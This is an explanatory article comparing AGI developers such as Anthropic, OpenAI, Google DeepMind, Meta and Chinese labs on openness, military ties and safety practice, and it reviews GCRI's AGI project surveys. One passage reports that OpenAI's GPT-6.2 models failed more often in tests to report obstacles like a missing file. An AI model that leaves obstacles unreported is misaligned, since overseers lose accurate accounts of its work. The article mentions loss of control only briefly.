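# How AGI developers differ in openness, military ties and safety practice

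## What is compared, and between which organisations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across most domains, whereas a narrow system handles a single task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. About a dozen organisations, mostly companies in the United States and China, either say they are trying to build AGI or already produce the most capable general-purpose models. These AGI developers differ in how much of their work they release, in their ties with armed forces and in what they do to keep their systems from causing harm. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, sorted AGI projects by these attributes in a 2017 survey. The institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* updated that survey.

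### What counts as AGI

Researchers and companies have never agreed on one definition of AGI. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, quotes a 1997 definition from work on international security, under which AGI could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its research page more loosely describes "a system that can solve human-level problems". Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one, and put the ChatGPT of that time on the lowest. Other definitions set the threshold at $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. METR reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of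 non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

A system could pass one of these tests and fail the next, so whether AGI has arrived depends partly on how AGI is defined. A comparison of developers should therefore not depend on the answer. Including only companies that use the term would also leave out Anthropic, one of the leading companies. METR cites statements of intent to build AGI from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek, but Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", a term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. "AGI developer" here covers both organisations that say they aim to build AGI and those that build the most capable general-purpose models, whatever they call their goal.

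### Why outsiders have a stake

Most people affected by these companies will never sign a contract with them. METR says AGI might bring far more intellectual labour to medicine, energy and science, have contested effects on jobs and wages, and pose severe risks. The risks fall into malicious use, such as help with a biological weapon; malfunctions, including systems escaping human control; and systemic risks to society. METR calls the impacts uncertain and adds that systems short of AGI could pose the same dangers to a lesser degree.

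Developers say their current models already raise some of these concerns. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities under its own risk scheme. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, which the company compares to giving each of its researchers a very capable assistant engineer. OpenAI shipped the models with tighter safeguards and conceded that these also block some legitimate security research. Even a bank or hospital that has never bought anything from OpenAI therefore has an interest in how strict the safeguards are, because attackers get help if they are too loose and defenders lose it if they are too tight.

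Avoiding a particular developer is also getting harder. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its future models on Google's Gemini. An iPhone owner may therefore come to rely on Google DeepMind's decisions without having chosen that developer.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale brought in more, so it is under no immediate strain. But obligations on this scale give a developer a strong reason to keep releasing products, and outsiders have reason to ask what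 would make it stop.

### The three attributes

Openness is the extent to which a developer lets other people have its models and the means of making them. The main thing a developer can release is a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are free for anyone to download. Anthropic's main model, Claude Fable 5.2, runs only on computers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and customers send requests to it.

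A military tie is any link between a developer and armed forces, from a defence ministry paying a laboratory for basic research to an air force using the laboratory's model to plan a strike. The term is so broad that knowing a developer has a military tie tells readers very little. The few projects with military connections that GCRI found in 2020 were mostly doing basic research. By contrast, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a periodic review by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships, as do xAI and Mistral. It also notes that Anthropic keeps limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations of military ties.

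Safety practice means the tests a developer runs to find dangers in its systems, the safeguards it builds to reduce them, and the power it gives someone to halt a release. Anthropic's newest release, for example, consists of two products with the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working on beneficial uses in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. The difference in risk between the two products comes from the filters and the vetting, which an outsider cannot judge from the model's abilities.

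### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Journalists and companies often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public. An open-source model also needs public code and enough information about its training, under a licence that lets anyone use, study and change the system. According to HeadTopics' *Classement IA*, people can download Tower-Plus 72B, a model from the Portuguese company Unbabel, and run it on a machine with 96 gigabytes of memory, but the licence forbids all commercial use. The model therefore has open weights but is not open source. When a developer releases weights without information about the training, people can use and modify the model but know little about what went into it.

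Openness also differs from transparency, which is the disclosure of facts about a model or a company. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, but the Future of Life Institute credits it with publishing its model specifications (documents on how a model should behave) and its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything). Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, it had found no published DeepSeek safety framework (a policy that names dangerous capabilities, the thresholds for them and the safeguards each threshold requires).

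Developers usually choose what to disclose, and outsiders may have no way to check it. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledged that in two tests its GPT-6.2 models failed more often to report obstacles blocking their work, such as a missing file. But Infobae points out that every performance figure in the announcement came from tests that OpenAI selected, including some it designed, with no independent measurements.

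The last confusion, between a safety policy and safe conduct, is probably the most harmful. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He argued that the listing strengthens the company's finances and therefore its resolve (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

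These two pieces of evidence are compatible, because a company may sincerely intend to go slowly and still decline to bind itself to a fixed rule. Others can hold Anthropic to Amodei's promise, but only later decisions, such as a costly delay, can show whether the company keeps it. A company's practice can also differ from its internal policies. The institute found the quality of Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but reported that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

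### The developers

The table below covers the nine organisations that the Future of Life Institute reviews. It gives their positions in December 2026 unless another date is shown.

| Developer | Country | Type of institution | Owner or control | Latest main model or series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
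| OpenAI | United States | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit parent | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors; Microsoft held about 27% after the reorganisation of October 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom and United States | Division of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a listed company | Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Gemini 4 Carbon (most powerful), Gemini 4 Neon (newest) |
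| Meta | United States | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half the votes | Muse series |
| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | United States | Unit of SpaceX, a listed company since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through SpaceX shares with extra votes | Grok 4.8, on limited trial |
| Mistral | France | Private company | Founders and outside investors, among them the chip-equipment maker ASML | Mistral Large series |
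| DeepSeek | China | Private company | Founder Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund High-Flyer financed it | DeepSeek V4 series |
| Alibaba | China | Listed group with a cloud-computing arm | The Alibaba Partnership, a body of senior managers, nominates most directors | Qwen4-Max |
| Z.ai | China | Company with a Hong Kong listing since January 2026 | Founders and investors; it began at Tsinghua University | GLM series |

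The model column goes out of date fastest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's trade roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same period but withheld its weights. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) is the source for describing Carbon as its most powerful model and Neon as its newest. Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, when Musk announced a limited release for that week, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*.

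Developers' names also change. SpaceX absorbed xAI and ran it as SpaceXAI. In October, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence", Musk said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Most of the evidence about this developer's conduct refers to it as xAI.

The comparison also includes four other organisations. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, one of which ranked first among open-weight models in the late-November ranking that HeadTopics describes. MiMo-V2.6 Pro, from Xiaomi, a company better known for phones and cars, was near the top of the same list. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, started with the single declared goal of building a safe superintelligence and no products to sell in the meantime. Ai2, a Seattle non-profit founded by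 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, which makes them much closer to open source than models released as weights alone.

Anthropic's form of control splits powers that usually go together. The company is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance investors' interests against a wider good. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents create five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of two special shares and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. A company that the seven co-founders own together holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on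 how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9%, so even together they cannot outvote the founders' company on these matters.

Anthropic presents the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and stresses that the trustees have no equity or share of the profits. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the founders also vote on the remaining directors, and that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, exempt from some ordinary requirements. The company is using that exemption to seat its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers and which make a board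 slower to respond to shareholders. The arrangement clearly protects Anthropic from investors. It is harder to say whether it would restrain the founders, because that depends on whether the trustees are willing to use their votes against them.

Zuckerberg controls Meta with more than half the votes but less than 15% of the shares, as Weinberg notes. Musk's supervoting shares likewise give him control of SpaceX.

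The developers are also not fully separate from one another. According to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and Alphabet and Microsoft both joined a $26 billion private placement alongside the listing. Google therefore profits when its competitor Anthropic does well, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Treating these companies as independent cases would overstate how much evidence the nine rows contain.

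### What a comparison can answer

People compare developers for different reasons, so it helps to separate three questions: which developers are more likely to cause harm, who is accountable for it, and which rules apply to which developers.

The likelihood of harm depends on what a model can do, who can get it and what safeguards limit misuse. Openness, military ties and safety practice all affect that likelihood. A developer that keeps its weights private can quickly cut off an abusive customer or tighten a filter, but one that releases them can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Military work includes uses in which an error may kill someone. Safety practice affects how soon anyone notices a fault. These differences give reasons to expect more or less harm, but not a probability. The reasons can also conflict, as when a developer with elaborate safeguards builds the more dangerous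 model.

Accountability is a separate matter, because the organisation most likely to cause harm may not be one that anybody can hold to account. The control column of the table shows who could dismiss the people in charge. At Meta that is effectively Zuckerberg himself, and at Anthropic it is mainly a trust without a financial stake. Openness and military ties complicate accountability. If a stranger removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, or an army uses a model in an operation, the developer is one of several parties involved in what follows.

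The rules a developer faces depend on its country, but also on where it sells stock, who its customers are and how its models are distributed. Investors know how much Anthropic spends on computing and how many votes each share carries because a company must disclose such things to sell stock to the American public. Mistral and DeepSeek, as private companies, have no comparable duty. Public code and weights cross borders that companies do not, and GCRI remarked in 2020 that the many projects with open-source code complicated the political geography of AGI. Rules can also explain conduct that looks voluntary. The Future of Life Institute attributes its ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to any leadership by the companies on safety. If that is right, government rules account for part of the difference between Chinese and American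 developers.

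## Selecting organisations and classifying them from public records

Any comparison of AGI developers depends on which organisations it includes and what evidence it uses to classify them. GCRI published its rules for both, so readers can check its results and work out how different rules would have changed them.

Seth Baum, the institute's executive director, did the first survey alone. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 research projects, in 30 countries according to GCRI's summary. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from a wider search.

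### Where the attributes came from

GCRI recorded seven attributes of each project: its type of institution, whether it published source code, its military connections, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. GCRI took these attributes from earlier arguments about AGI risk that had little data behind them.

The list includes military connections largely because Shulman (2009) worried that nations would compete to build AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance" and that the contest could destabilise relations between them. Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project, favoured open-source development because he feared that large corporations would concentrate wealth and sway government policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that open development could be more dangerous, since giving everyone the same code would make the race to finish first closer.

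Baum and colleagues (2011) asked AGI experts to compare development by corporations, by open-source communities and by the US military. The experts disagreed, especially about the open-source and military options. Their disagreement was a good reason to collect data, but it also limits what can be concluded from the data. For example, knowing that a project has military funding isn't enough to determine whether it is more dangerous than a project without it.

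A mathematical model of an AGI race by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) explains several of the other choices. In the model, risk rises when there are more projects, when each more strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and when they are closer in ability, because skimping on safety then brings a larger relative advantage. GCRI therefore counted projects and compared their goals. It also wanted to measure ability, but public sources rarely reveal it, so the survey uses project size as a rough substitute.

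### Finding the projects

In 2017, Baum searched 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists, and ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. The 2020 survey added newer issues and proceedings, Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and suggestions from readers of the first survey.

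A project qualified if it described its work as AGI or was trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. GCRI required groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to say explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. It explained that there were too many such groups to examine one by one. Including them all would also have swamped the results and shown only that many people were working on deep learning.

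GCRI also excluded 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. It suspected that some used the term to attract attention.

The 2020 survey then counted a project as active if it had at least one visible update from 2018 to 2020. A research paper, a blog post or a change to a website was enough, even if it didn't show progress towards AGI. The survey used the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, to check dates. The rule for counting a project as active is generous, and the 72 projects include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had already shut down when the survey appeared.

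### Rules for the three contested attributes

The authors then coded each project, which in social science means sorting written evidence into fixed categories so that cases can be counted. These are the 2020 rules for source code, military connections and safety.

| Attribute | Category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | Yes | Anyone can download some source code from the project's AGI work |
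| | Restricted | No AGI code is open, but some is available on request |
| | No | No AGI code is available either way, even if the project releases other code |
| Military connections | Yes | The project belongs to a military organisation, receives military funding or collaborates with armed forces in some other way |
| | No | The project states that it does not collaborate with militaries |
| | Unspecified | The evidence does not settle the matter |
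| Engagement on safety | Active | The project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety |
| | Moderate | The project acknowledges safety issues but has no dedicated effort |
| | Dismissive | The project argues that safety concerns are incorrect or misguided |
| | Unspecified | There is too little evidence to judge |

Releasing a fraction of the code is enough for a "yes" on source code, and the rule does not mention trained weights. A "yes" therefore requires much less than full open source. Baidu and Tencent both got a "no" because the code they released was unrelated to their AGI work.

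The military rule is also broad, counting any connection, however small, even through work unrelated to AGI. LIDA, a University of Memphis project that models how minds work, got a "yes" because the US Navy had funded one of the group's earlier systems and used it to distribute jobs.

When evidence about safety conflicted, GCRI chose the more engaged category. It counted the company Susaro as active because Susaro promised to build an unprecedented degree of safety into its systems, although the company's leader had dismissed a class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent.

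### OpenAI, DeepMind and Leabra

GCRI marked OpenAI "yes" for source code because the company had published some on GitHub. It marked military ties "unspecified" because it found nothing that settled the question. It rated OpenAI active on safety because the company's stated mission included safe AGI and the company collaborated with DeepMind on long-term safety research.

DeepMind ended up in the same three categories, but its military entry took more judgement. Its owner, Google, had extensive US defence contracts, which GCRI thought were unrelated to DeepMind. DeepMind researchers had pledged in 2018 not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, a narrower promise than refusing all military work. GCRI therefore marked the military entry neither "yes" nor "no".

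Leabra is a computer model of human cognition based on the biology of the brain. Randall O'Reilly leads the project, which moved from the University of Colorado Boulder to the University of California, Davis. The project publishes its code. GCRI gave it a "yes" for military connections because the US Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Lab had funded it. GCRI also rated it active on safety, the same category as DeepMind and OpenAI, citing a single 2017 paper that offered "some initial ideas" for making brain-like AGI safer.

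GCRI also contradicts itself about that paper. The introduction to its project entries says the paper should have earned Leabra a "moderate", but the entry itself and the survey's totals list Leabra as active. GCRI acknowledges that other researchers could interpret the same evidence differently, but doesn't report how often two independent coders would agree. Small differences in the safety totals therefore don't mean much.

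### How much changed between 2017 and 2020

Comparing the two published surveys directly would be misleading because the second used a wider search and slightly different rules. GCRI therefore applied the new method to 2017 and found 70 projects active that year, 25 more than Baum had originally listed. The reconstruction is imperfect because nobody can search Crunchbase and GitHub as they stood in 2017, but old profiles tend to stay online. The table gives GCRI's counts, all under the 2020 coding rules, and percentages calculated from those counts.

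| | 2017, original list | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At least partly in private corporations | 11 (24%) | 32 (46%) | 39 (54%) |
| At least partly in academic institutions | 20 (44%) | 21 (30%) | 15 (21%) |
| Source code openly available | 25 (56%) | 32 (46%) | 33 (46%) |
| Military connections | 10 (22%) | 10 (14%) | 9 (13%) |
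| Active on safety | 13 (29%) | 16 (23%) | 18 (25%) |

The first two columns differ because of the search, and the last two because of changes over time. Of the list's net growth of 27 projects, 25 came from finding projects that already existed. The other two came from changes over the three years, when 13 projects stopped and 15 started.

The share of projects publishing code, for example, barely moved between 2017 and 2020. The drop from 56% to 46% between the first and last columns came entirely from the search, so a reader comparing only those two columns would wrongly conclude that AGI research had become more secretive.

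The shift towards companies was partly real. Roughly two-thirds of the rise in private corporations' share came from the wider search, which used a database of companies. But the number of private corporations also grew from 32 to 39 over the three years, while academic projects fell from 21 to 15. GCRI attributes the academic decline mainly to project leaders moving to other work or retiring.

Changes to the coding rules had much less effect than changes to the search. GCRI lists 46 entries that it coded differently in the two surveys: 22 because the projects had changed, 18 because the rules had, and 6 to correct mistakes.

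Military connections were rare in every version. Of the nine connected projects in 2020, the main exceptions to basic research were Cyc, a Texas company's project that had won a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, and Soar, a University of Michigan project whose spin-off company advertised military applications. Two Chinese projects joined the list after 2017 by collaborating with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. (GCRI counts ten connected projects for 2017 but names only nine, and Cyc seems to be the one missing.)

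The count of nine projects with military connections is a minimum, because 61 of the 72 projects were unspecified. GCRI thought that many of the 61 probably had no military connection, but it could not establish that. Only two projects got a "no": AERA, an Icelandic project whose leader criticises military AI, and the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding limited it to civilian purposes. On safety, 38 projects were also unspecified. The finding that most projects were not active on safety includes these 38, some of which may have done safety work without publicising it.

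### The three clusters

GCRI saw three clusters in the 2020 data. The first was companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and were active on safety, including OpenAI and DeepMind. The second was academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge and were not active on safety, many of which had funding from military research agencies. The third was small private companies with a range of goals and no activity on safety. GCRI found most of this last group through its wider search. Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 29 were private corporations, and GCRI found 19 of those on Crunchbase or GitHub.

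Companies and universities tend to state different goals. Of the 45 projects based at least partly in companies, 26 had a stated goal of benefiting humanity, while 12 of the 15 academic projects had a stated goal of advancing knowledge. Only three of the 45 company projects listed profit as a goal, so companies' stated goals may not reflect their actual ones.

The difference on safety is much weaker than the clusters suggest. By a count of the entries in GCRI's appendix, 9 of the 42 purely corporate projects were active on safety (21%), against 4 of the 13 purely academic ones (31%). The corporate share is higher only if projects rated moderate are included (45% against 38%). With only 13 academic projects, neither gap is reliable. Leabra does not fit the clusters either, because it was an academic project with military funding that pursued knowledge and was active on safety.

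### What the method misses

The rule on deep learning is now the most outdated. Under it, GCRI excluded Google Brain because the group focused mainly on machine learning, even though it had worked with DeepMind on AGI. GCRI also looked closely at seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI project at any of them. Yet it included Tencent's AI laboratory, whose website stated no interest in AGI, because Tencent had said that a program for playing a video game would help it advance towards AGI.

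GCRI knew the rule was risky and warned that the picture would look substantially different if AGI came from deep learning. Today's leading general-purpose models are built with deep learning. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute reviews, only OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook, with a project called CommAI) appear among the 72. Four of the other six, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, did not yet exist, but Alibaba did, and GCRI examined it and left it out.

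Treating every military connection alike also groups together projects that have little in common, such as Cyc's terrorism contract and the Navy's job-distribution system. GCRI argued that a broad definition was more informative because so few projects had any military connection. That was reasonable in 2020, but the category would do little to distinguish leading developers today, when most of them want defence customers.

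The survey was also probably better at finding military funding in universities than in companies. It drew on websites and the acknowledgements in research papers, where academics customarily name their funders. Companies have no similar custom, which may help explain why six of the nine projects with military connections were at universities. Classifications also depended on what counted as part of a project. Uber had worked with the US Army Research Lab on a flying taxi service, but Uber AI Labs was marked "unspecified" because the laboratory itself did not seem to have military contracts.

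GCRI used only public evidence and searched only in English, so its count of five projects led from China is probably too low. Secret programmes would not appear at all, so GCRI concludes only that the public record gave no sign of any military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Private companies can also be hard to find. Six of the projects active in 2017 became publicly visible only later, so GCRI estimated that about six more were not publicly visible in 2020.

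### How the choice of organisations changes the result

Each project counts once in the totals, whatever its size. Thirty of the 72 were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. The largest had more than 100 people. Grouping the 2020 entries by type and size gives very different results.

| Projects included | Source code openly available | Military connections | Active on safety |
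|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 33 (46%) | 9 (13%) | 18 (25%) |
| 45 at least partly corporate | 16 (36%) | 2 (4%) | 10 (22%) |
| 15 at least partly academic | 11 (73%) | 6 (40%) | 5 (33%) |
| 6 largest | 4 (67%) | 0 | 3 (50%) |

Soar is in both the corporate and academic groups. The six largest projects are those GCRI rated large or medium-large: Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project, OpenAI, Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious.

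The same entries and coding rules give different results depending on which organisations are selected. In 2020, university projects were generally open and had a good deal of military funding, while most companies kept their code private and hardly any had military connections. Half of the six largest projects were active on safety, twice the share in the full list.

Which group to use depends on the question. The largest projects probably matter most for the likelihood of a catastrophe because they have the most people and computing power, although GCRI cautions that a small group could succeed by luck. A government that wants its rules to reach every developer needs the long list, including hobbyists. The Future of Life Institute's later index covers only nine prominent companies, so it can examine each in far more detail but can't show how common any practice is among smaller developers.

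## Establishing how open an organisation is

In 2020, GCRI judged openness by whether anyone could download some of a project's source code. That test suited projects in which people had written most of the system by hand. A modern general-purpose model consists of a fairly short program and billions of weights learned in training, so a developer can publish the program without giving outsiders anything useful to run. Assessing a developer's openness now requires checking what it has released, on what terms, and for which of its models.

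### What a developer can release

| Release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Research papers | Learn the methods and, with enough money and data, try to reproduce them |
| Inference code (the program that runs a trained model) | See how the model is built, and run it if the weights are available too |
| Weights | Run the model privately, retrain it for new purposes, study its internal workings and keep using it after the developer withdraws it |
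| Training code | See exactly how the developer trained the model, and repeat the process on other data |
| Training data | Search for private, copyrighted or dangerous material and, with the training code and enough computing power, rebuild the model |
| Evaluation results | Compare the developer's claims about abilities and risks with those of other developers |
| System prompts and behaviour specifications | Compare what a model does with what the developer wanted it to do |

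Weights give outsiders the most freedom, including the freedom to remove a model's safeguards, but they reveal little about the training.

Evaluation results are easy to overrate. Of the 13 companies examined in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 12 published results on their models' abilities. Only two, IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, also published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how many of the test questions had appeared in its training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorised answers.

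Training code is even scarcer. Of the 13, only IBM released code that others could use to both train and run its model. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports the same pattern across the industry. The most common form of release for notable models in 2025 was an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Customers can test the model's answers but can't inspect the model, and the developer can change or withdraw it.

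Closed models also vary in how closed they are. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered API access only to selected partners, in a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Even a downloadable model may differ from the product with the same name. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, Meta gave extra safety training to the version of Muse Spark it later released, because people would run it without other guardrails. Testing the downloadable version therefore doesn't fully show how the model in Meta's apps behaves.

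### What a licence can restrict

Weights come with a licence. A company that breaks the terms can be sued, though nothing in the file enforces them. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, long used for ordinary software, let anyone run, change and sell a model as long as they keep the legal notices.

Other licences are more restrictive. SoylentNews reports that in 2023 Meta required developers with more than 700 million users to obtain a separate licence for Llama 2, and banned the use of Llama to train other models. The terms for Muse Spark Open apply to many more companies. A business with more than $20 million in revenue over the past twelve months must sign an agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Mistral allows commercial use of its Large 4 model but requires a commercial licence to offer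 it to others as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

These terms mainly stop cloud companies from selling a model that someone else paid to train. The $20 million threshold would probably never affect a hospital that runs Muse Spark Open for its own staff. The terms also do very little for safety, because a criminal can ignore the licence and run the model.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit, maintains the definition of open source that most of the software industry accepts. Its ten conditions include free redistribution and no discrimination against any person, group or field of work. A licence with a revenue threshold doesn't meet the definition because it treats some users differently from others, and neither does one that bans commercial use, because it excludes a whole field.

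In 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a separate definition of open source for AI. It requires the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Very few developers provide that detail. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which met OSI's data requirement. A model can therefore have a fully permissive licence, as DeepSeek's models do, and still not be open source under OSI's definition.

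Developers and campaigners disagree about whether OSI's standard is the right one. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research in 2023, argued that existing licences did not suit systems trained on large amounts of outside data, because users could face more liability if a model's output infringed someone's copyright. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's director, accepted that its approved licences might fall short for AI. Some free-software advocates instead find the 2024 definition too loose, because it lets a developer describe its training data without releasing it.

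Pineau's argument about liability is a reason to write new licences, but not to include a revenue threshold in them. She defended the threshold as a balance between sharing information and the cost to Meta's business.

### What the developers have released

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its language models closed for six years. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025) dates the change to a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. But money wasn't the only consideration, since OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it worried about misuse.

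In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller one can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Users can see both models' full chains of reasoning, which OpenAI says makes the models easier to debug and trust, but neither model includes content filters, according to Ruiz and Patel in *OpenAI’s open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*.

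OpenAI's flagship model remains closed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the first Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely on its own. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards, and some of the usual safeguards can't be applied to a downloaded copy of a model.

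**Google** has the same division between Gemini, which is closed, and Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. Google introduced Gemma in February 2024, saying it had used the same research and technology as for Gemini and wanted to help developers build AI responsibly. It released the early Gemma models under its own terms, which prohibited certain uses. Wan and colleagues report that Google cites security as a reason for withholding some information about Gemini.

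**Meta** has changed its policy most often. From Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, it let people download its main models. Pineau said that being open had made her researchers more careful about safety. Meta then released Muse Spark as a closed model. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), this change came after Meta fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta partly reversed that decision by releasing Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a computer with a single graphics card, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said American developers needed fewer restrictions on training data if their open models were to lead Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He also promised to release the weights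 of Muse Spark, and Meta did so on 15 October. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Spark has 816 billion parameters (weights), about 27 times as many as Glimmer.

By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI unit, said Meta generally does not release its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta had published no performance figures for Muse Wonder, so the same worry seems to apply to Meta.

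xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. The licence for Grok 2.5 forbids using it to train other general-purpose models. By then, xAI's main model was the closed Grok 4. Releasing an older model gives researchers something to study, but the developer gives up much less than it would by releasing its current one.

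**Chinese developers** have released much stronger models. In August 2026 the leading open-weight models included Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which The Straits Times describes as rivalling the top American systems. People can also download Z.ai's GLM models and Xiaomi's MiMo models. Their licence terms differ a little. DeepSeek uses permissive licences such as MIT, while Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name.

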